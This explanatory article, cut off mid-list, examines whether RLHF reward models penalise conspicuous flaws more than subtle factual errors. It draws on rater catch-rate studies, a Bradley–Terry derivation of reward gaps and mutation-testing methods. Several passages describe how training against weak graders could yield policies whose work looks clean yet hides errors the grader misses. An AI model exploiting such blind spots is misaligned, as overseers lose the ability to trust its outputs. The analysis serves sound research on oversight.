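# Do Reward Models Punish Conspicuous Flaws More Than Subtle Factual Errors?

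## What a reward model is and what the question asks

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number meant to track the answer's quality. Paying people to grade every answer a language model produces during training would be far too slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to grade the rest. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

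The scores can only be as good as the judgements behind them. If people reliably mark down garbled text, broken formatting and off-topic answers but often miss false statements, the reward model may deduct a lot for flaws anyone can spot and little for errors that take knowledge or checking to find. Whether reward models behave this way is an empirical question, and a difficult one, because "a larger deduction" can mean several things and a good grader should sometimes deduct more for the conspicuous flaw.

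### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons between answers. A developer generates two answers to a prompt and asks a person (an annotator) which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the usual format as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected".

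As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only better than the alternative, and both answers in a pair may be wrong. Annotators also work under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that they may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

To turn these comparisons into a scorer, developers usually take a trained language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the end of the text into one number. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $r_\theta(x, y)$ for the score that the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that the first answer beats the second:

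$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ stands for "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of the following loss over all the collected pairs as small as possible:

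$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 points above the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and about 3.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 points below. The strongest corrections therefore come from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

Two properties of this formula matter here. First, it depends only on differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A score of 4.5 therefore means nothing by itself. One can instead study the reward gap, which is the score of a correct answer minus the score of a flawed copy of it, for the same prompt.

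Second, the label records which answer won, not why. Rejecting an answer because it recommends an overdose produces the same label as rejecting one because of a spelling mistake. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that the training signal leaves out which quality decided the comparison and how much it mattered, so the reward model has to infer this from patterns across many pairs. Developers have tried to restore some of this information. According to Lambert, Meta trained the reward model for Llama 2 with a margin term, so that an answer rated 5 had to beat an answer rated 2 by more than an answer rated 4 did. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. Even with a margin, the label shows only how much better the winner was overall.

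*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model barely separating a true sentence from a false one. The true sentence describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes it false. The reward model scored the true sentence 4.48 and the false one 4.47, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 50.25% chance that the true sentence is preferred. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66, higher than both. This is one hand-picked case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

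### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy (the language model being filtered or trained) generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Only the order of the scores matters, so a correct answer with the top score is returned whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

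In reinforcement learning the policy does change. Its parameters move, over many rounds, towards answers that score well. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ is the average over answers sampled from it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage of training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward is only a proxy, and a policy that chases it without restraint tends to find answers that score well and are bad. In this setting the size of a gap can matter as well as its sign, since a larger difference in reward generally pushes the policy harder.

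### Other kinds of grader

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which gives the whole answer a single score. Developers also use three other kinds of grader, and there is no reason to expect them all to miss the same kinds of errors.

A model judge is a general language model given written instructions to grade or compare answers, and it often writes out its reasons first. *CAMEL* (2026) notes that a scalar reward model takes little compute to run but outputs only a number, whereas a judge produces reasoning that people can inspect but uses more compute with every word it generates.

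A process reward model scores each step of a solution. It is trained on steps labeled correct, neutral or incorrect, so in principle it can locate a bad inference in an otherwise tidy proof. An outcome reward model instead learns to predict whether the final answer is right. Lambert notes that an outcome model's training labels depend only on the final answer, so they never record errors in reasoning.

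Programmatic checkers use no learned judgement. For a mathematics problem, a short script extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. Lambert's example asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the reward is 1 if the extracted answer is 77. For code, the checker runs unit tests. How noticeable an error is does not affect the score. In the primes example, spelling and elegance make no difference, and a solution that ends in 78 gets nothing. But nobody has a script that decides whether a medical explanation is accurate, and a script that reads only the last line misses any errors above it.

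### Conspicuous is not the same as severe

A flaw's conspicuousness is easy to confuse with its severity. Conspicuousness is how likely a given reader is to notice the flaw in a given time. Severity is how much harm, or loss of usefulness, the flaw causes someone who relies on the answer. The example used here is an invented answer about an invented medicine, whose correct dosage line is "Take 5 mg once a week."

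| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Conspicuous** | A trivial typo: "Take 5 mg once a weeek." | A garbled dosage line: "Tkae ## mg onc a ####." |
| **Inconspicuous** | A slightly wrong date in an aside: the medicine went on sale in 1954, and the answer gives 1953. | A plausible but wrong dosage: "Take 5 mg once a day." |

How conspicuous an error is depends on the reader. A pharmacist who knows the medicine might catch "once a day" immediately, while a patient or a hurried annotator would miss it. How severe an error is depends on what the answer is for, so the wrong date would be a serious error in a patent dispute.

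There is some evidence that an error's obviousness and severity can vary separately. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025), in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, planted errors such as changed numbers and flipped negations in German translations of English sentences, then had GPT-4o rate obviousness and severity on separate five-point scales. In an evaluation set of 1,000 translations, half of them with errors, obviousness was largely independent of severity. Because the ratings came from a model, they only estimate what people would notice. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o to favour the middle of each scale, which would tend to weaken any correlation, although severity and loss of meaning still correlated strongly under the same instructions.

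Researchers can score the severity of errors directly. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades factual errors from 0 to 4, with imprecisions that keep the gist at the bottom, errors that mislead a typical reader around 2.5 to 3, and confident invention at the top. Two of the models it tested were wrong equally often, but one had a larger share of severe errors. The averaged scores of three human raters on 519 answers had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, but a single rater's scores reached only 0.66, so one person's opinion of how bad an error is should not carry much weight. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that converts documents into text, also bases its penalties on severity. The first error at each severity level generally receives the full penalty however long the page is, on the grounds that one wrong number can mislead a reader even if the rest is correct.

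A larger deduction for a conspicuous flaw counts against a grader only when that flaw is no more severe than the subtle one. A grader should deduct more for the garbled dosage line than for the wrong date, because the garbled line leaves the patient with no usable dose. It should not deduct more for the typo than for the wrong dosage. The harder cases compare flaws of similar severity. The garbled line and the wrong dosage both ruin the answer, so a good grader should deduct about the same for each. If anything, the wrong dosage deserves more, because a patient who sees gibberish will look for the dose elsewhere, while a patient who reads "once a day" will take the tablets.

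If a reward model deducts more for scrambled text than for a date that is off by a year, that does not show that it over-penalizes conspicuous flaws, because any sensible grader would do the same. The most informative comparison is between a typo and a wrong dosage. If the model deducts as much or more for the typo, disagreements about how to rate severity cannot justify its scores.

### Three questions in one

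"Do reward models punish conspicuous flaws more?" could be asking any of the following:

1. Is the reward gap larger when the flaw is conspicuous?
2. Does the flawed answer rank below the correct one more often when the flaw is conspicuous?
3. Does training against the reward remove conspicuous flaws faster?

The average score drop and the share of cases in which the flawed answer scores lower can rank flaws differently. Suppose a typo lowers the score by 3 points in 80 cases out of 100 and raises it slightly in the other 20, while a wrong dosage lowers it by 0.1 points every time. The average drop is far larger for the typo, but only the wrong dosage always scores below the correct answer. Best-of-N selection between the correct and flawed versions would reject every wrong dosage but choose the version with the typo in a fifth of cases.

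In real reward models, too, gap size and ranking can change by different amounts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with one trained on graded preferences. The second model misranked 35% fewer pairs (282 against 433), and the average margin of its mistakes was 87% smaller (0.501 points against 3.827). Some of the difference in margin may reflect scale, since the two training methods may spread scores over different ranges. Any raw gap has this problem, so it needs to be compared with something else. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides one such comparison. For questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, part of its score depends on whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A 0.1-point deduction for a wrong dosage means little if two equally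 good answers routinely differ by a whole point.

Ranking has its own complication, since a grader can flag more flawed answers simply by being stricter with everything.

The question about training differs most from the other two. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and found that benchmark accuracy predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. When they then trained policies against 17 reward models, accuracy above a fairly low level made little difference, and several high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy did. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this gap between accuracy and training results. It proves that training is slow when the reward varies little across the answers the policy produces, and accuracy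 does not determine how much the reward varies. How quickly training removes a flaw therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a policy almost never misspells a word, the reward model has few misspellings to punish, however large the penalty for each.

This problem becomes more serious as models produce more proofs, programs and analyses that their graders cannot easily check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the mistakes of model judges across 20 combinations of models, subject and grading format. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the mistakes were endorsing wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. When these judgments are used as rewards, each such endorsement rewards the policy for an invalid solution. If the errors that get through are mostly subtle, training could produce a policy whose work looks increasingly clean but still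 contains serious mistakes that the grader cannot detect.

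## How people miss errors and how their misses enter the reward

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran an early test of which flaws actually change a person's overall opinion of an answer. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error and answered yes or no for each:

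- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to abilities or opinions that a chatbot doesn't have
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual error
- misrepresentation of something in the prompt
- self-contradiction

A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Using a separate group matters because people who have just looked for errors weigh them more heavily in their overall score, an effect that Hosking and colleagues confirmed in their own data.

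They then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt also lowered the score, but by much less. Grammar and spelling had no weight, but only because the models made too few such mistakes for the regression to estimate their effect. The result therefore shows how factual errors compare with refusals and irrelevant material, but not with typos.

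### Do raters not notice, or not care?

When factual errors have a low weight in overall scores, the people giving the scores may have missed them, or they may have noticed them and not minded much.

Indifference to truth seems unlikely to explain why people miss errors. PRISM is a public dataset in which people from 75 countries described what they want from AI and then rated real answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read 1,500 of the free-text descriptions and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 answers. Participants gave "factual and informative" an importance score of 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. But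 length, which the survey had never asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with their ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals got about 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, and refusal or disclaimer language was associated with ratings about 2 points lower.

Chen and colleagues' participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The study did not check whether the answers were true, so it can't show that anyone overlooked an error. But the result suggests that people reward answers that seem accurate, and judge accuracy partly by how an answer looks. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that its evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

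The second experiment by Hosking and colleagues tests more directly whether people notice errors. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the outputs. They also checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

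| Writing style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three styles, crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative one, while the researchers found the most there. The crowdworkers had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The two groups' rates were much closer for flaws visible on the page. In the default style, crowdworkers found repetition in 3.2% of outputs and the researchers in 5.1%. Crowdworkers found irrelevant material in 6.3% and the researchers in 10.2%, and crowdworkers reported more formatting errors than the researchers did.

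These numbers are rough, because the 300 outputs covered five writing styles (two others varied the complexity of the language), so each of the researchers' figures is based on about 60 outputs, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The figures are also error rates, which don't show what share of the real errors the crowdworkers caught, since some of their flags may have been wrong.

### Catch rates in more recent studies

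Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, come closer to measuring the share of errors that people catch. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases section by section. Further reviewers decided the cases where these annotators disagreed or where GPT-5 flagged an error that they had not flagged. Measured against the decisions of reviewers with medical credentials, an individual annotator caught 21% of the errors. When annotators did flag something, the reviewers agreed 87% of the time.

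In this study, the medical professionals caught the fewest errors, at 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The most likely reason is that the students and researchers had to find at least one source for every answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. The groups worked on different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is some evidence that hiring doctors is not enough.

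The 21% may be too low because the reviewers saw comments from annotators and GPT-5, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have led them to confirm an error that wasn't there. The reviewers were also not very consistent. Pairs of medical reviewers agreed on 81% of the sections they both saw, but that is hardly better than chance because they called nearly everything an error.

Most preference data contains judgements of whole answers, and these track errors only loosely. Cecil and Freedman found a correlation of −0.39 between an answer's overall accuracy rating and the share of its sections that contained errors. Most of the longer answers that annotators rated fully accurate had an error in at least one section.

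Raters often miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their source text and found inconsistencies in 128.

The results for mathematics are more encouraging. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models side by side. Of 2,143 maths questions with a definite answer, 23% had one right and one wrong response, as graded by two models that had to agree. Of these, users picked the right response 74% of the time. Wrong choices turned up on complex formulas and calculations that need precision, such as taxes and discount rates. So users catch many errors, at least when they wrote the question and can check the result.

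### Readers miss errors they could have caught

Psychologists have shown that people miss errors that contradict things they know well, so raters may miss factual errors even when they know the facts.

The Moses illusion is the classic demonstration of how people miss errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. When Erickson and Mattson first tested such questions in 1981, people who knew the relevant facts still accepted the false premise 52.3% of the time. The illusion occurs only when the wrong name is related to the right one, and it disappears when Nixon replaces Moses.

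In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) ran four experiments with 914 people to try to rule out two obvious explanations for why people accept false premises in questions. People might notice the mistake and politely ignore it, so every question came with a multiple-choice option for questions that could not be answered. Participants in the second experiment still accepted 52.6% of the false premises. They might also not have known the facts, so the experimenters quizzed them afterwards, and the figure was still 52% after dropping every question whose fact the participant could not recall.

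An incentive to try harder did not seem to help people spot the false premises. In the last two experiments, some participants gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They accepted an average of 7.8 false premises out of 20, compared with 8.9 among participants without the incentive. They chose "don't know" more often but did not give more correct answers, which suggests that the money made them more cautious. If the same holds for annotators, paying them more for accuracy would not be enough to make them catch more errors.

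Speckmann and Unkelbach favour the explanation that readers check only whether a sentence roughly matches what they remember, and "Moses" is close enough to "Noah" to pass. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" in the sentence about Schrödinger's cat is the same kind of swap. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite earlier work in which people fell for the illusion less often when the text was harder to process. If that carries over to chatbot answers, fluent prose makes errors easier to miss, which would fit what Hosking and colleagues found for authoritative writing.

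Proofreading experiments can directly compare how often people catch conspicuous and inconspicuous errors. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) gave 48 people passages of about 350 words, each with eight misspellings, eight grammatical errors and eight errors of meaning, such as swapping "smokers" and "nonsmokers". Readers had seven minutes per passage, which was ample. They found and corrected 76% of the misspellings, 63% of the grammatical errors and 39% of the errors of meaning.

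In some passages Shafto printed the errors in bold italics, so that readers only had to correct them. This raised performance by 37 percentage points on errors of meaning and by 16 points on misspellings. The gap between the two kinds of error shrank from 37 points to about 16, so a little over half of the original gap came from noticing errors and the rest from correcting them. Shafto's explanation is that readers can see a misspelling in a single word, but have to combine several words to notice an error of meaning, which takes attention. Earlier experiments that Shafto cites support this, since background noise made readers worse at finding errors that depend on context but not at finding misspellings.

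Shafto's errors of meaning were all detectable from the surrounding text. A date that is off by a year isn't, so people rating chatbot answers probably catch fewer than 39% of errors like that. They are also comparing two answers and considering tone, completeness and usefulness, whereas Shafto's readers only had to look for mistakes.

### From noticing rates to reward gaps

A simple model shows what these misses do to a reward model. Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a copy that has one flaw. With probability $q$ the rater notices the flaw and picks the correct answer. Otherwise the two answers look equally good and the rater picks one at random. The correct answer then wins with probability

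$$P = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap between the correct answer and the flawed copy. Over many such comparisons, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-P \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-P)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - P$, so the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the actual share of wins. Solving for the gap gives

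$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{1+q}{1-q}$$

If raters notice a garbled dosage line 95% of the time, the correct answer wins 97.5% of comparisons and the fitted reward gap is 3.66. If they notice a plausible but wrong dosage 20% of the time, the correct answer wins 60% and the gap is 0.41. The two flaws do about the same harm, but the reward model deducts roughly nine times as much for the garbled one.

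The next table applies the formula to some of the catch rates above. The rates come from different tasks, so the results only give a sense of scale.

| Noticing rate | Source of the rate | Correct answer wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Assumed | 97.5% | 3.66 |
| 0.76 | Misspellings, Shafto | 88% | 1.99 |
| 0.39 | Errors of meaning, Shafto | 69.5% | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | Assumed | 60% | 0.41 |
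| 0.12 | Medical professionals, Cecil and Freedman | 56% | 0.24 |

The 74% that Jung and colleagues measured on maths questions corresponds to a noticing rate of 0.48 and a gap of 1.05, if the other 26% were votes for the wrong answer and not ties.

The gap grows fastest when the detection rate is already high. Raising the rate from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.63 to the gap, as much as raising it from 0.20 to 0.77. Flaws that nearly everyone sees therefore get very large penalties, and the ratio between penalties depends heavily on the exact detection rate of the most conspicuous flaw.

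The formula does not include severity. If raters spot "weeek" as reliably as they spot the garbled line, the typo also gets a gap of 3.66, because even a trivial flaw decides the comparison when two answers are otherwise identical. Most real pairs differ in many ways, and a rater will forgive a typo in the better answer, so severity does have some effect on the labels, but only for flaws the rater notices.

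Collecting ten times as many labels from the same raters would not help, because it would only establish more precisely that the correct answer wins 60% of the time. This problem differs from ordinary labelling noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make most of their mistakes when two answers are close in quality. The chance of a correct label is $\sigma(\beta \Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in quality and $\beta$ sets how careful the annotators are. Fitting Bradley–Terry to those labels multiplies every true gap by the same $\beta$, so a flaw that deserves twice the penalty still gets twice the penalty. When mistakes depend on how conspicuous the flaw is, those ratios change. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows more generally that when evaluators' attention is uneven, the Bradley–Terry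 scores can be wrong even with unlimited data.

Majority voting makes the imbalance slightly worse. If five raters judge each pair independently and the majority decides, the correct answer beats the one with the wrong dosage 68% of the time, which raises the gap from 0.41 to 0.77. The gap for the garbled line rises from 3.66 to 8.80, so it goes from about nine times the dosage gap to more than eleven times.

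### What breaks the assumptions

The coin flip is the most doubtful assumption. There is some support for it. LMArena users sent more than 1,000 prompts that were just greetings, and Jung and colleagues found that users declared a winner in 79% of these cases even though the two replies often barely differed. But raters who miss an error may also go by style. Let $s$ be the probability that a rater who misses the error picks the flawed answer. The correct answer then wins with probability

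$$P = q + (1-q)(1-s)$$

With $q = 0.20$, this falls below one half once $s$ exceeds 0.625. The flawed answer then wins more often than the correct one, so the reward gap turns negative and the reward model learns to score the flawed answer higher. With $q = 0.95$, no preference for style could make the gap negative. The preference needed for the subtle error is fairly modest, and the evidence suggests that it exists. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and the authoritative outputs had more factual errors than the default or cautious ones.

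Raters who notice a flaw may still choose the flawed answer because they are careless or think the flaw is unimportant. If they pick the correct answer only 95% of the time after noticing a flaw, the ratio between the two penalties drops from nine to seven.

The derivation also assumes that raters always compare a flawed answer with a correct one. Suppose they sometimes compare the garbled line with the wrong dosage directly. They usually notice only the garbling, and if they choose at random when they notice both flaws or neither, they prefer the wrong dosage 87.5% of the time. Gaps of 3.66 and 0.41 would predict 96%. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot match all three win rates and its fit is a compromise. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, the penalties are about 2.8 for the garbled line and 0.54 for the wrong dosage, or roughly five to one. Mixed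 comparisons therefore reduce the imbalance but still leave it large.

Expert raters would help if they noticed more errors. Cecil and Freedman's results suggest that this depends at least as much on looking things up as on credentials. Raising the detection rate from the professionals' 12% to the AI researchers' 37% would increase the gap from 0.24 to 0.78.

Labels can also come from scripts or language models. If a script compares final answers in mathematics, $q$ is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a bad step that happens to lead to the right one. When $q$ is 1, the formula gives an infinite gap, which in practice means that the gap grows until training stops. If a language model writes the labels, $q$ is that model's catch rate, and the reward model learns to miss the errors that model misses instead of those a person would miss. GPT-5 caught 71% of the errors that medical reviewers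 confirmed in the study by Cecil and Freedman, but its own flags helped decide which sections they reviewed, so this figure overstates its catch rate. People may also catch more errors with help from a critic model.

The hardest assumption to assess is that the reward model treats all wrong dosages alike. It might generalise from the dosage errors raters caught to the ones they missed, and so penalise subtle errors more than their catch rate implies. But it might also learn to distinguish the errors raters catch from those they miss. Suppose the 20% average catch rate combines two groups: a fifth of dosage errors are absurd and raters catch 80% of them, while the rest are plausible and raters catch 5%. A reward model that cannot tell the groups apart gives every dosage error a gap of 0.41. One that can tell them apart fits the labels better by giving absurd errors a gap of 2.20 and plausible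 ones a gap of 0.10, which more closely reproduces the raters' failure to notice plausible errors.

A small piece of evidence suggests that reward models can penalise errors that raters miss. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) altered the reference lists of answers and measured how much less often four graders, including the trained reward model Skywork, preferred them. All four preferred the answer less often when the publication years were replaced with incorrect past years. Few raters would look up a publication year, so Skywork may be penalising an error that it could hardly have learned directly from its labels. It may instead have reacted to something else, such as a year that conflicted with the text.

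### Three possible causes

Raters' misses are one explanation for a reward model that deducts little for factual errors. Two others would produce much the same scores.

The reward model may lack the knowledge to recognise a factual error. If the language model it was built from does not know the right dose of a drug, perfect labels on other questions won't enable it to recognise a wrong one. It can still recognise garbled text, which takes no medical knowledge.

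Or the reward model may have learned style as a stand-in for quality. Even if raters catch most errors, the better answer in a typical pair is often also longer, tidier or more confident, and these features may be easier to learn than truth. A reward model that relies on style could penalize a garbled sentence but miss a changed number, because the change leaves the style intact. The stand-in need not be length. In the same citation study, the three other graders significantly preferred longer answers, but Skywork did not.

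The explanations overlap because raters who miss an error and choose by style also teach the reward model to reward style. Separating the explanations requires checking what the underlying model knows and running two retraining experiments, both scored on errors that were not in the training data.

| Cause | Ask the underlying model whether the statement is true | Retrain on the same pairs with fact-checked labels | Retrain with raters' original labels on pairs matched for style |
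|---|---|---|---|
| Raters missed the errors | It usually knows | Gap for subtle errors grows | Gap stays small |
| The model lacks the knowledge | It usually doesn't know | Gap stays small | Gap stays small |
| Style stands in for quality | It usually knows | Gap stays small if style still predicts most winners | Gap grows |

The last column is based on the idea that style no longer predicts the winner when both answers in a pair are equally long, tidy and confident. Matching the style would therefore force the reward model to learn from the errors if the raters had caught them, but would leave it little to learn from if they had missed them.

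The knowledge check takes much less work than retraining, and researchers can run it one error at a time, as Speckmann and Unkelbach did when they quizzed their participants. Passing the check rules out only ignorance as the reason for missing an error. The participants knew about Noah and still answered "two". Similarly, a language model may give the right dose when asked, but a reward model built on it may fail to use that knowledge when it scores an answer.

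## Building pairs of correct and flawed answers

To measure how much a reward model deducts for a flaw, researchers need two answers that differ only in that flaw. Preference data rarely contains such pairs, so researchers make their own by inserting one error into a correct answer. Software engineers have done the same with programs since the 1970s and have run into most of the problems with this method.

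### Mutation testing in software

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches bugs by planting bugs in known places, since nobody knows where all of a program's existing bugs are. Jia and Harman describe the procedure in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small change. The rule for the change, such as replacing "and" with "or", is called a mutation operator, and the changed copy is called a mutant. The tester then runs the tests on every mutant. If any test gives a different result than it gave on the original program, the tests have killed the mutant. If none does, the mutant survives, and the tester has found a kind of bug that the tests miss.

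*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on software testing, describes a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a if a < b and b otherwise. One mutant always returns b. A test with a = 2 and b = 1 misses the change because b is the right answer, but a test with a = 1 and b = 2 kills the mutant. Another mutant replaces < with ≤. No test can kill it, because it takes a different path from the original only when a and b are equal, and then both paths return the same value.

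Testers call a harmless change like this an equivalent mutant. Equivalent mutants make good tests look bad, so the kill rate should be the number of kills divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. According to Jia and Harman, no program can identify all equivalent mutants, so people have to identify many by hand.

Single small changes can stand in for complicated real bugs if tests that catch simple errors also catch complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that such tests often catch much more complex errors too, and called this the coupling effect. Experiments on small programs have supported this claim. In one that Jia and Harman describe, tests written to kill single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes.

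A planted bug can also change a program's internal behavior without changing its output. Strong mutation testing counts the bug as detected, or "killed", only if the final output differs. *Weak Mutation Testing and Completeness of Test Sets* (Howden, 1982) introduced a weaker standard, which requires only that the changed part of the program compute a different value when it runs.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) scripted a simulated support desk that handles refund requests correctly, then planted one fault in each of 300 runs, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. In 200 of these runs, the reply to the customer was identical to the reply in the correct run. A model judge that read only the request and the reply could not detect these faults. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.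 Before counting a missed flaw against a grader, researchers should check that the flaw appears in what the grader reads.

### Do mutants stand in for real errors?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they compared a test suite that missed it with a slightly improved suite that caught it. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, the improved suite should also detect more mutants, and for 73% of the bugs it did. Imitating 32 of the other 95 bugs would have needed mutation operators that the tools lacked or had implemented too weakly. One of these bugs came from searching a name for its first dot instead of its last. For the remaining 63, the researchers could think of no operator that would imitate the bug.

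Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a larger test suite kills more mutants and finds more bugs simply because it contains more tests. When they compared suites of the same size, the correlation between kill rate and bug detection was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs, and the rest mostly added noise. Still, the suites with the highest kill rates found significantly more bugs than randomly chosen suites of the same size. Both studies are compatible with using mutants to find what a test misses, but not with reading a kill rate as the percentage of real errors a test would catch.

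The results also depend on who plants the errors. Andrews (2005) found that mutants made by fixed operators resembled real faults, but faults that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. In *LLMorpheus*, Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025) had language models write the mutants. In a case study of four real bugs, their tool produced either the same bug or one that made the same tests fail. But 20% of the surviving mutants they examined from one model were equivalent to the original code.

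In RewardBench 2, reward models had more trouble with text errors that models made naturally than with errors induced on purpose. Severe errors may also be hard to imitate with a single edit. When Wang had experts classify factual errors by cause, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to recall a fact correctly and none were fabrications. Among the more severe errors, 14% were recall failures and 39% were fabrications. Changing one word in a correct answer can produce a realistic wrong date, but not an invented court case with a page of analysis built on it. Planted errors are therefore better suited to comparing penalties for different flaws than to estimating how many natural errors a reward model would catch.

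### A procedure for text

In the analogy, the correct answer is the original program, a flawed copy of it is a mutant, and the reward model is the test suite. The reward model kills a mutant if it scores the mutant below its clean parent, the correct answer it was made from. The FBI benchmark applied a similar idea to model judges. A careful version for reward models has six steps.

1. Verify the parent. Someone who knows the subject checks each claim against a source. Otherwise the planted "flaw" may be an improvement. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, give the example of deleting an element from a diagram that should never have contained it.

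2. Apply one operator in one place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mubric*, derived 201 operators from 1,000 pairs of real answers by having a language model list what was wrong with each rejected answer and group the defects that recurred. Each operator says when it applies and what to do. One, for answers with explicit reasoning, tells a language model to keep the final answer and make a reasoning step invalid. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) uses a narrower method: brackets mark the facts to change, and a language model replaces them with plausible falsehoods. The output then goes through further rounds that add more errors. This is useful for checking whether the score keeps falling as errors pile up, but for a single-flaw pair the brackets should mark only one fact.

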